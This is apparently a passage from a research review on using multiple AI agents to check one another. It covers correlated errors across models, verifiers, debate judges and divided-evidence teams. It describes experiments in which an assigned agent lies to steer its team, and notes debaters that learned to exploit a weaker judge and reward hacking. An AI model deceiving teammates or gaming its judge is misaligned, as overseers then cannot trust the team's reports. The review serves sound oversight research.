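Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimity in ambiguous or novel situations as a possible warning. This advice doesn't apply to every question, since Liu's four models were right on 99.5% of the MATH-500 questions on which they all agreed. Wang and colleagues test each unanimous answer by retrieving evidence against it and asking the model again. The model changed 14.0–26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of its right ones. It kept most of its wrong answers, probably because it interpreted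 the new evidence with the same misconception. Wang and colleagues also check whether the eight explanations for an answer support one another. With both checks, their system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions with an error rate of 9.0%, compared with 13.4% across all the unanimous questions.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Switching to a model from another family removes only part of the error correlation. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. Ghanem (2026) explains in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that changing vendors addresses shared training methods and tests, and part of any shared ancestry, but may not be enough because the two models typically still share training data.

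Much training data comes from the same public sources, so models can learn the same errors. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. It found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable to attack and that the models made broadly the same coding errors.

Models can also inherit errors from one another, because developers often train an existing base model further or use distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A buyer may be unable to find out about such links. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

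Training models to follow instructions seems to make them more similar. Goel and colleagues compared Falcon3 7B with Llama 3.1 8B and found a CAPA of 0.04 between the base versions and 0.17 between the instruction-trained versions. They suspect the increase arises because developers use similar sets of instructions. They also tested a Falcon model built on Mamba, an architecture that processes text differently from the usual transformer. Its instruction-trained version had a CAPA of only 0.07 with the instruction-trained Llama. Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training, but this comparison suggests that architecture can still make a difference.

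Shared tests may also make models' errors more alike, because developers who rely on the same tests will tend to correct the same weaknesses and overlook the same remaining ones. Ghanem argues that shared tests are one of the causes, but doesn't measure their effect, and expects that changing vendors would help with them. Goel and colleagues point out that proving how much similarity harms oversight would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable, which nobody has yet found.

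A designer can measure how similar a producer and checker are without knowing why they are similar. Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the producer's errors that the checker misses by the share of independently planted errors that it misses. In the company purchase, if the second reader misses 46% of the first reader's errors but only 10% of planted ones, the ratio is 4.6, where 1 would indicate independence. To calculate the ratio, the buyer would need lawyers to check a sample of the first reader's claims, and the planted errors would have to be about as hard to spot as real ones.

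## Experiments with AI verifiers and debaters

Two agents that answer a question separately can expose an error only by disagreeing. In a working team, the checker more often sees the producer's finished answer and has to decide whether it is right. Checking can be easier than answering. For example, checking a completed Sudoku grid only requires reading its rows, columns and boxes. But checking can also be harder, because a fluent explanation may lead the checker into a mistake it would not have made alone. Researchers have tested checkers that receive only the finished answer, and judges that also read arguments about it.

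### One model marks another's answer

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine datasets ranged from Sudoku and competition mathematics to general knowledge and graduate-level science. One model, the solver, answered each problem. Another, the verifier, received the problem and the answer, reasoned about them in writing and marked the answer correct or incorrect. The main comparison uses 21 of the models and leaves out the 16 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

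A verifier can make two kinds of mistake, rejecting a right answer or accepting a wrong one. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Lu and colleagues combine both kinds of mistake in a measure of how much the verifier improves the solver's results:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

In the company purchase, the contracts agent is right on 900 of 1,000 claims, or 90%. Suppose a lenient checker accepts 891 of the right claims and 60 of the wrong ones. It judges 93.1% of the claims correctly, and 93.7% of those it accepts are right, a gain of 3.7 points over the agent alone. A strict checker that accepts 810 of the right claims and 20 of the wrong ones judges 89% correctly, but 97.6% of those it accepts are right, a gain of 7.6 points. The less accurate checker therefore gives the buyer a more reliable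 report, although it also sends back 90 correct claims.

Verifier gain estimates the benefit of rejection sampling, in which the solver keeps producing new answers until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues tried this with 144 pairings of smaller models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The actual improvement followed the predicted gain, more closely with ten attempts than with three. The prediction assumes that the solver will eventually produce a right answer. If the contracts agent misreads a clause the same way every time, rejecting its claim does not help unless another agent or a person takes over the claim.

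### Strong models as their own checkers

Verification helped most when the verifier and solver came from different model families, less when they came from the same family, and least when a model checked its own answers. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate verifiers overall. But they were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, so their greater skill did not make them better at improving their own work.

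A simple example shows how a model can gain less from checking its own work as it improves. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 problems wrong, 20 through slips and 10 through misconceptions. When it checks its own work, it accepts every right answer, catches every slip and misses every misconception. It therefore accepts 80 answers, of which 70 are right, so accuracy rises from 70% to 87.5%, a gain of 17.5 points. A better model makes only 5 slips and has 8 misconceptions. It accepts 95 answers, of which 87 are right, so accuracy rises from 87% to 91.6%, a gain of 4.6 points. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 62% rather than 33%, because most of its remaining errors are misconceptions. A verifier with different misconceptions could catch some of those eight.

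Strong models may also have already checked their answers, in which case asking them to check again is unlikely to add much. Lu and colleagues searched the solvers' answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families.

Training models to reason seems to widen the gap between checking their own answers and checking those of other models. In both Qwen families, the trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers than the base models did and gained less from checking themselves, but they became more useful as verifiers for other families.

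Part of the advantage of checking models from other families comes from how the comparison works. Verifier gain can't exceed the solver's error rate, so a strong model checking itself has little room to improve, while the average across other families includes weak solvers that leave more room. A strong model's wrong answers also tend to come from difficult problems, where any verifier would struggle. Better evidence comes from 108 pairings of smaller models from different families. The more a solver's written solutions resembled the verifier's own, the more of its wrong answers the verifier accepted. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, though models of similar ability may also write alike.

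Lu and colleagues count the DeepSeek models in their experiment as a different family from Qwen, but these are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. A verifier with a separate training history might do better than their averages indicate.

The gains from verifiers also depended on the task, and were larger on logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions of fact. To check a Sudoku grid, a verifier needs only the rules, but to check a claim about chemistry it needs much the same knowledge as the solver. Lu and colleagues say there is also no shortcut for checking the product of two matrices, although Freivalds' check is one. It saves little work on their 4×4 matrices, however, and the verifier would have to use it without being told to.

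### Judging research proposals

A checker can be very capable in general and have all the evidence, yet still lack the judgement a task requires. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. The models could read all the proposal text the researchers had read.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them rated the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers from different pairs agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance.

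Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 clear pairs of proposals, for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The others scored as low as 41%, and nearly all the results were compatible with guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests, did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues also varied how much five of the models reasoned before answering. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum, and it was the only one of the five to improve both at comparing two proposals and at scoring them one at a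 time. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. The results show no sign that this skill improves with general ability.

One cause of failure was too much context. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models gave this a lot of weight anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, which implies that it was right on only about four of the 18. Giving a checker more of the producer's context can therefore make it a worse judge if it focuses on the wrong part.

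The labels are opinions, and a model that disagrees with one may be right. The researchers had 90 minutes for each batch of five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues studied recordings of the discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to a researcher misreading the proposal and another 23% to different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work. Rereading the proposal can correct a misreading, but only an experiment could settle many of the other disputes.

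### Early debate trials

Unlike a lone verifier, the judge in a debate hears arguments from agents who may know more than it does. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier trials of debate, whose results depended heavily on who had access to the evidence.

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer difficult questions about long texts. The following year, Michael and colleagues let human debaters read the whole text and hid it from human judges. The judges did better after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

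Khan and colleagues (2024) still hid the text from the judge but used language models as debaters. Debates between strong models helped both human judges and weaker model judges, and helped more when the debaters were made more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested weak models as judges of stronger ones. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

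Both debaters can see the text that is hidden from the judge, so each can notice when the other misrepresents it. With a single adviser, only the adviser can see the text, so the judge has nobody else to ask about it.

### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate without hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Each human judge chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. About half the judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

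Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants heard from a single adviser, a copy of the same model that argued for either the true or the false statement. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance, but their confidence rose.

The improvement in the debate group is statistically significant, but the evidence that debate worked better than a single adviser is weaker. The debate group started ten points lower and finished nine points higher, but the percentages imply groups of only 92 and 80 people, which could differ by nine points by chance. The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is also modest, since guessing would give 50%. The judges' confidence was some guide to their accuracy. Among all participants who read a debate and then either judged alone or joined a group discussion, 61.3% were right, compared with 74% of those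 who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

The same debates did much less for AI judges:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |

The only statistically significant changes are the human judges' gain, GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's drop in accuracy. Every AI judge except Gemma, a very small model, was still more accurate after the debate than the human judges were. The AI judges' training data probably included the relevant facts, so the debaters added little new information. For Claude Sonnet 4, the single adviser was no better than debate and lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

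Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start from a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 held more firmly to its assigned belief after a debate. Its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% when the belief was false and rose from 91% to 93% when it was true. Hearing a single adviser moved it away from the assigned belief, raising its accuracy from 11% to 21% when the belief was false and lowering it from 92% to 75% when it was true. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, as debate raised its accuracy from 4% to 20% when it started from a false belief. The judges were told both to answer from their assigned point of view and to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so these results may partly measure which instruction each model prioritized.

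Debate seems to help most when the debaters know more than the judge but the judge can still follow them, as was the case with the human judges. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability, and Gemma may have been too weak to evaluate their arguments. Carro and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively because they did not vary the gap in ability while keeping everything else the same.

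### Several judges

Adding judges helped more when the judges were people than when they were models. When Carro and colleagues combined the human judges' verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

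Panels of AI judges were not significantly more accurate with seven members than with three. Discussion favoured wrong answers when all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from three developers, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The instructions for the mixed panels also gave the judges different personas, with details such as age or nationality, so the mix of models may not be the only cause of the improvement.

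### The critic's first message

Judges can know as much about the case as the debaters do. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let the judge see the whole problem and the proposed answer. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, gave an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy, the critic, independently decided whether the answer was right and explained why. A weaker model then judged the answer. In the single-adviser condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

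The table shows how much debate improved on the single adviser in points of macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights the judge's performance on right and wrong answers equally. The last two columns show how often the judge had done some checking of its own when it reached the correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, given only the answer | Judge checked, given a debate |
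|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 78% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 94% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 67% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61% | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five judges. For the Gemini and Qwen3.5-35B judges, most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers that they would otherwise have accepted. Opus 4.5 rejected too many right answers when it worked alone, and benefited mainly by accepting more of them.

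Nearly all of this came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the three judges reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time, and their scores were statistically indistinguishable. For checking finished answers to problems like these, one independent criticism worked about as well as a full debate. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which the experiment did not test.

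One of the programming problems shows what a useful criticism looks like. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure with n points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's program treated this as impossible only if s was less than n, but the sum can't be smaller than 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs, drew up a table of checks and accepted the program. The critic gave the correct minimum and an input that would break the program. With three points the sum must be at least 5, but the program would treat a sum of 3 as possible. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced the example and rejected the program.

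In another case, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, ignored a correct criticism. The critic pointed out that a program gave wrong results when its input was zero, but the judge wrote a table in which the program handled zero as a special case. The judge could have checked the program and found no such special case, but it accepted the program with high confidence.

In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone can't explain why only three judges improved. The gains followed how much better the critic was than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones when each worked alone. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic had little or no such advantage, and the judges also checked less themselves once a critic had spoken.

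Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. When Elasky and colleagues simplified the Qwen3.5-35B judge's instructions, its gain remained significant but shrank, because some of the original difference came from an unusually poor result with the single adviser.

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic improved a weaker judge's verdicts even though the critic was a copy of the proposer. This need not conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that models add little by checking their own answers, because that study measured how much a verifier's verdict improves the solver's answers. A copy can help the judge as long as it recognizes errors that the judge would miss, but it may still share the proposer's misconceptions. Elasky and colleagues did not test whether a critic from another model family would find more errors.

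### Objections a judge can check

Verification and debate both require a verifier or critic that knows something the agent relying on it doesn't, such as a missed clause, a counterexample or the fact that an answer contains a mistake. Whoever makes the final decision must also be able to check what the critic points out. In plain verification, the checker both looks for errors and makes the decision, and it fails if it shares the producer's misconception. In a debate, a separate judge decides, so a good critic may not help if the judge doesn't check its points.

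In the common-shock example, the second reader of the contracts disagrees with the first on 108 claims and is right on 54 of them. If the lead agent accepts every objection, it corrects 54 errors and introduces 54 new ones, so the report still contains 100 errors, the same number as if it had rejected every objection. The objections reduce errors only when the lead agent checks them. If it reads the disputed clause each time and decides correctly in nine cases out of ten, about 57 errors remain.

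The form of the objection affects how much the judge must know. If the contracts agent reports that no other contract lets a customer cancel, a critic can refute this by quoting one clause that does, and the lead agent needs to read only that clause. If the critic replies that the report seems too optimistic, the lead agent has to go through the contracts itself. Many disputes about research proposals are like the second case, because no passage in either proposal shows which is better.

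Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both parts of the condition before relying on debate for a new kind of task. The designer first checks whether the critic classifies a small sample of answers, already known to be right or wrong, better than the judge does alone. Then somebody reads a few debates to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims or only summarizes them. If either test fails, more rounds of argument are unlikely to help. The buyer could do this with a few dozen contract claims that lawyers have already settled.

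A judge that passes these tests may still fail if developers train the debaters on its verdicts, because the debaters can learn what it fails to check. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained on a weaker AI judge's verdicts became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. Also in 2026, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns high marks without doing the task properly.

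## Experiments that divide or remove overlapping knowledge

In most experiments with verifiers and debaters, the checker has the evidence it needs, and researchers measure how well it judges. Other experiments divide the evidence among agents, give one agent a false version of it, or remove agents from the team. These are the most direct tests of whether a team checks less well when its members' knowledge overlaps less.

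### Hidden profiles

Psychologists devised the hidden profile, a type of task, to study groups of people. The facts that every member knows favour a wrong choice, while facts that only one member knows point to the right one. The members together know enough to choose well, but they do so only if they share what the others don't know. Stasser and Titus published the classic experiment in 1985, and later studies found that groups favour information that everyone has.

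In an example from *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, choose a warehouse for relief supplies after a storm. All four know that Central Depot is near a highway and has modern loading facilities. Each also knows something the others don't. Agent 1 knows that Bayview Warehouse has lost half its roof, Agent 2 that flooding has put Central Depot's foundation at risk, Agent 3 that the depot's generator no longer works, and Agent 4 that Hilltop Storage is the only site with a full staff. Agents 3 and 4 never mention their facts, and all four agents choose Bayview, including Agent 1, which knew about the roof.

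Only one agent holds each of these facts, so no teammate can notice if it is left out. On HiddenBench, a set of such problems by Li, Naito and Shirado, the same model disclosed 68.5% of its private facts. If two agents held each fact and each disclosed it independently at that rate, about 90% of the facts would be disclosed. Copies of one model probably leave out many of the same facts, so the real gain would be smaller.

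A team may choose wrongly because it never heard the decisive fact, or because it heard the fact and drew the wrong conclusion. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates these causes by recording which facts reach the deciding agent, then comparing that agent's answer with the one the same model gives when it has everyone's evidence. The warehouse team failed in both ways, because two facts were never shared and Agent 1 disregarded one that it had.

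### One liar and one honest witness

Overlap should also help a team when one of its agents lies. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Truth Is Distributed* with a framework called ForesightSafety-TIDE. In one of its 120 stories, a turnip starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah to a green bottle, and Lucas back to the pantry. Five agents each play a character and know only what that character saw. They read one another's testimony, discuss it for three rounds and vote on where the turnip is.

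In the honest version, all five agents tell the truth. In the deceptive version, one key agent, here Hannah, knows the answer and tries to keep the others from finding it, for instance by claiming that the turnip later went back into the bottle. Only the key agent and a witness who is always honest, here Lucas, saw the last real move.

Yan and colleagues ran every story with teams of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. They counted the votes of the four agents other than the key agent and required three for a majority.

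| Result of the vote | Everyone honest | Key agent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the liar's location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| Majority for another location | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| No majority, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.5% | 42.2% |

One liar therefore cut correct majorities by 58 points, even though another agent had seen the same event and reported it truthfully in the discussion. The other three agents seldom adopted the honest witness's account. The share of their statements that endorsed the liar's account rose to 70.7%, while the share that endorsed the witness's fell to 25.4%.

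Much of the drop in correct majorities follows from the design. The agents know that at most one of them may be unreliable. Yan and colleagues made sure that the testimony in every deceptive story fits exactly two endings, the true one if the key agent is unreliable and the liar's if the honest witness is. An agent that saw neither version of the ending should therefore answer "unknown". The rise in majorities for the liar's location, from 4% to 43%, is a clearer failure.

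The lie also matched what one or two truthful agents in each story had last seen, because they missed the object's final move. Mason, for example, saw the turnip go into the bottle and nothing after that. Lucas could not refute Hannah outright either, since moving the turnip to the pantry does not prove that nobody moved it later.

Two agents with the same evidence can reveal a dispute without being able to settle it, like the two readers of the contracts in the company purchase. Each story has only two witnesses to its ending. A third would have settled the dispute, because the agents know that at most one of them is unreliable.

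A further test with GPT-5.5 measured how much an honest team depended on the key agent, one of its two witnesses. When the key agent gave no testimony and left before the discussion, the other four agents still reached a correct majority in 93 of the 120 stories, about as often as when it had testified truthfully. When it gave false testimony and then left, they did so in only 37. A designer who looked only at the honest runs would conclude that the team needed just one witness.

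### Observers without evidence of their own

Yan and colleagues also added to the deceptive stories three observers who read the public testimony and discussion but had seen none of the events. Observers who only read the finished discussions reached a correct majority in 32 runs, almost the same as the four honest participants, who did so in 31. But these observers reached a majority for the liar's location in only 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants. When observers joined the discussion, majorities for the liar's location fell by 90%, and correct majorities fell too.

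The testimony fit two possible endings, so the observers had good reason to be unsure. Their doubt was still useful, because a buyer with such observers would know to have someone recheck the contracts, which is much better than acting on a false report. But the observers couldn't determine what had happened, because that took first-hand evidence about the disputed event.

### Finding the unreliable source

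A team of agents may be able to identify a false report without duplicated evidence if other agents' reports contradict it. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, test this with the OffQuery benchmark. In some problems, they split a patient's record without overlap, giving one agent the symptoms, another the medication, another the laboratory results, and so on. Other problems divide reports about a disaster among bodies such as hospitals and transport authorities. One agent also receives invented evidence that supports a wrong answer but conflicts with the full record, and the background information that all the agents share contains false statements.

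Across seven models, teams identified the unreliable agent 14.3% of the time on average. Cases average five to eight agents, depending on the problem set, so guessing would succeed about 15% of the time. The teams still answered 64.7% of the questions correctly, often because the answer did not depend on the false facts.

False facts that a team retains can do harm later. Wan and colleagues took 100 medical cases that a team had answered correctly while retaining false information, and asked for a full assessment and treatment plan for each. They found that 43% of the plans were inconsistent with plans made from the true record. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a team has checked its information.

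The lack of overlap explains only part of the failure. A model with the complete true record identified the unreliable agent 75% of the time on average, but Wan and colleagues reached 58% with the divided evidence by using a procedure called ReGround. It finds two agents whose claims conflict and asks the others for evidence about both. It adds the less supported agent to a list of suspects, then tests each suspect against evidence from agents not on the list. The divided evidence was enough to expose most of the unreliable agents that a fully informed model could, but ordinary discussion didn't elicit it. These tests had exactly one unreliable agent, which makes elimination easier than it would be in practice.

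Dividing the evidence also lowered accuracy when all of it was true. GPT-4o agents went from 94% to 88% correct on one set of medical questions and from 91% to 80% on another.

In the company purchase, then, having agents read different documents can sometimes replace having two agents read the same one. If the contracts agent reports that a customer's contract has expired, an agent that sees steady payments in the accounts can challenge the report without reading the contract. But a misread cancellation clause may not show up in the accounts, and then only another reader of the contracts can catch the mistake.

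### Sending the list as well as the count

Agents can also create overlap while they work by sending each other evidence instead of only a conclusion. Chen and colleagues show this with a problem in which four agents each hold a list of four words and the team must count how often "delta" occurs. The word appears two, one, two and zero times in the four lists, so the answer is five. In an untrained team, Agent 2 reports two occurrences although its list has one. The agents repeat their counts without showing their lists, and all four finish with a total of 18.

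Chen and colleagues then trained the model to share, request and use information. In the trained team, Agent 3 wrongly reports that its list contains no "delta", but it also sends the list itself (delta, delta, beta, epsilon). Agent 1 counts the words and corrects the figure to two, and all four agents finish with the right total.

Agent 3 was still wrong about its own data after training, but the team recovered because a teammate could see that data. This is one selected case. Across all problems of this kind, training raised the share of agents that listed all their data from 55.3% to 65.4%, and the team's success rate from 63.5% to 68.9%. Training also changed other behaviour, so the lists may not explain the whole improvement.

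Four words cost almost nothing to send, whereas sending a 200,000-token pile of contracts would bring back the full cost of overlap.

The training reward that Chen and colleagues used also has a drawback for cross-checking. An agent earns it by sharing information that makes the correct option look more probable to its teammates, and the probability is calculated as if every report they receive were true. An agent can therefore earn a reward for correcting a false report but not for confirming a true one, because the confirmation doesn't change the probability. Agents trained this way may become better at sharing new facts without becoming more willing to corroborate facts already reported.

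### Facts that no agent can see

A team of agents can fail because it lacks one fact. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol 40 logs, each recording 60 changes by three teams to one shared setting, and asked which version was current. The last change could be any of three kinds, each leading to a different version. When the model could see that change, it answered all 40 correctly. When Heng hid it, the model got 12, 17 and 14 right at three levels of reasoning effort, while guessing would have got about 13. A planner working with a verifier also got 13 right, as did a majority vote of five answers. Adding one sentence that stated the current version raised the score back to 40.

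A companion study repeated the test on 80 new logs with two Claude models. Claude Haiku 5.5 got at most six right, fewer than the 27 expected from guessing. In 76 of the 80 cases it answered as if the hidden change had made no difference, which was always wrong. Several copies of this model would therefore have agreed on the wrong version almost every time.

Heng also describes conflicts that no agent can see, although each has evidence about part of the problem. This can happen in the overlapping design for the company purchase because its four agents form a ring, and each shares one type of document with each neighbour. Suppose each agent matches the customers in its two piles. The first matches "Meyer" in the contracts to "Meyer Group" in the accounts, the second matches "Meyer Group" to a customer number in the source code, and the third matches that number to "Meyer Holding" in the filings.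 The fourth then matches "Meyer Holding" to a different customer in the contracts. Each match may look reasonable alone, but together they treat two customers as one.

Heng tested agents on 40 sets of matches between vocabularies for describing conferences. A single agent that saw every proposed match left no hidden conflicts. When separate agents each handled one pair of vocabularies, conflicts remained in 9 of the 40 sets. Rechecking each pair found none of them, while checking the whole network found all nine. Pairwise overlap is enough if the connections between agents form a tree, but if they form a ring, someone has to check the matches all the way around the loop.

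### Removing the planner or the verifier

Removing an agent can take away evidence, skill, computation or all three. Heng reanalysed published results from TeamBench, a set of tasks in which a planner, an executor and a verifier have different permissions. Across 164 combinations of model and task, removing the planner lowered the pass rate by 11–14 percentage points, and removing the verifier lowered it by 11–12.

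These losses don't show how much the overlap itself helped, because a team with fewer agents also used a different amount of computation. The full team did 13.4 points better than a single agent that lacked the task's specification. Its advantage over a single agent that had all the information was small and not statistically significant (36.0% against 31.1%, after Heng discounted failures caused only by a missing sign-off). The roles seem to have helped mainly by bringing together information that the permissions had separated.

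### Pruning agents and messages

Designers who remove agents or message links from a team to save tokens usually judge the result by the accuracy of the team's final answers. In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) cut one message link at a time and ran the team again to see how much each link contributed. They then trained a small network to predict which agents and links a new team could do without. They tested the network on teams of Qwen3-8B agents, using six sets of problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming.

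| Removed | Average accuracy | Accuracy on programming | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.63% | 88.40% | none |
| 25% of links | 90.05% | 88.75% | 1.7% |
| 50% of links | 89.77% | 90.62% | 2.2% |
| 75% of links | 90.13% | 89.38% | 5.3% |
| 20% of agents and 25% of links | 90.71% | 90.69% | 25.1% |
| 20% of agents and 50% of links | 89.01% | 86.88% | 23.3% |
| 40% of agents and 25% of links | 88.71% | 81.88% | 42.6% |

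Removing 20% of the agents, or one agent in a team of five, cut token use by a quarter and slightly raised accuracy. The gain is partly due to selection, because Li and colleagues picked this setting after comparing all six settings on the same kind of team. With teams built by three other methods, the same setting still saved tokens but raised average accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 points.

Removing 40% of the agents lowered average accuracy by 0.9 points, mostly because of a 6.5-point drop in programming. Li and colleagues suggest that different roles in a programming team may contribute different skills in writing and testing code. The programming test had only 124 problems, so the drop amounts to about eight of them. The choice of what to remove also matters, since most of the resulting teams did worse than the original when Li and colleagues cut links at random.

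All the agents in these teams receive the same question, so removing one loses a separate attempt at the problem and perhaps a distinctive skill, but no evidence. The result therefore can't justify removing the second reader of the contracts. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of an agent's value as a safeguard. Yan and colleagues' honest teams did about as well without the key agent's testimony, so a pruning method that measured only honest performance could easily have removed one of the two witnesses. If it had kept the one that later lied, no agent would have been left to report the real ending. Yan and colleagues did not test a team without the honest witness, which would be the most direct way to measure how much pruning harms a team when an agent is faulty.

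### Repeated messages and separate access

Removing a repeated message differs from removing an agent's access to evidence. If five agents repeat the contracts agent's claim that no other customer can cancel, the team still has only one reading of the contracts. Removing the repetitions loses no evidence and may prevent a false impression of agreement. In Yan and colleagues' deceptive stories, the liar's account travelled further from agent to agent than the honest witness's. By the last round, among agents whose statements carried only one of the two accounts, the false account had passed through 2.7 steps on average and the true one through 1.3. Yan and colleagues recommend that designers distinguish first-hand evidence from relayed reports and check whether apparently separate reports have the same source.

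Findings about pruning links between agents that share a question don't carry over to teams whose evidence is divided. Agents with the same question can both keep working on it after the link between them is cut. In a divided team, a message may be the only way for an agent to learn what a document contains, and a short summary may leave out the one figure that a teammate needed.

### Who reads both documents

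Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, tested dividing the evidence in reviews much like the one for the company purchase. They planted 73 conflicts in the documents for 11 due-diligence tasks by changing a figure in some places but not others. They ran three models in each of three arrangements, with about the same spending on each arrangement. In the first column of results, a team gets credit if its agents between them read both conflicting figures.

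| Arrangement | Both figures read | Conflict flagged in the report |
|---|---|---|
| One agent reads everything itself | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| A lead agent may use helpers | 62.8% | 24.2% |
| Helpers must divide the documents, and the lead reads none | 68.7% | 13.2% |

The teams that had to divide the documents read more of the conflicting figures than the single agent but flagged fewer conflicts. Most of the loss occurred when helpers reported to the lead, which received both figures in only 24.4% of cases. A helper has little reason to pass on an ordinary-looking figure if it doesn't know that another document contradicts it.

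The teams flagged more conflicts than the single agent did on the same cases when one helper had read both figures (34.2% versus 22.5%), but fewer when different helpers had read them (10.0% versus 18.9%). Cases fell into these two groups according to how the documents happened to be divided, not by random assignment. But the single agent's similar results in both groups suggest that neither was much harder than the other.

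This is good evidence for giving one agent both the contracts and the accounts, as the overlapping design does, but not for giving the contracts to two agents. An agent with both documents can notice that their figures disagree even if no other agent has either document, but then no other agent can catch its misreadings.

The arrangement with optional helpers did best. It allowed the lead to assign overlapping reviews, but overlap does not clearly explain its success. With the two GPT models, helpers reported both figures in less than 1% of cases. Most of the improvement came from Claude Haiku 5.5, which read both figures in 21% of cases when working alone and 56% when it could use helpers. It may have found more conflicts simply because it covered more of the documents.

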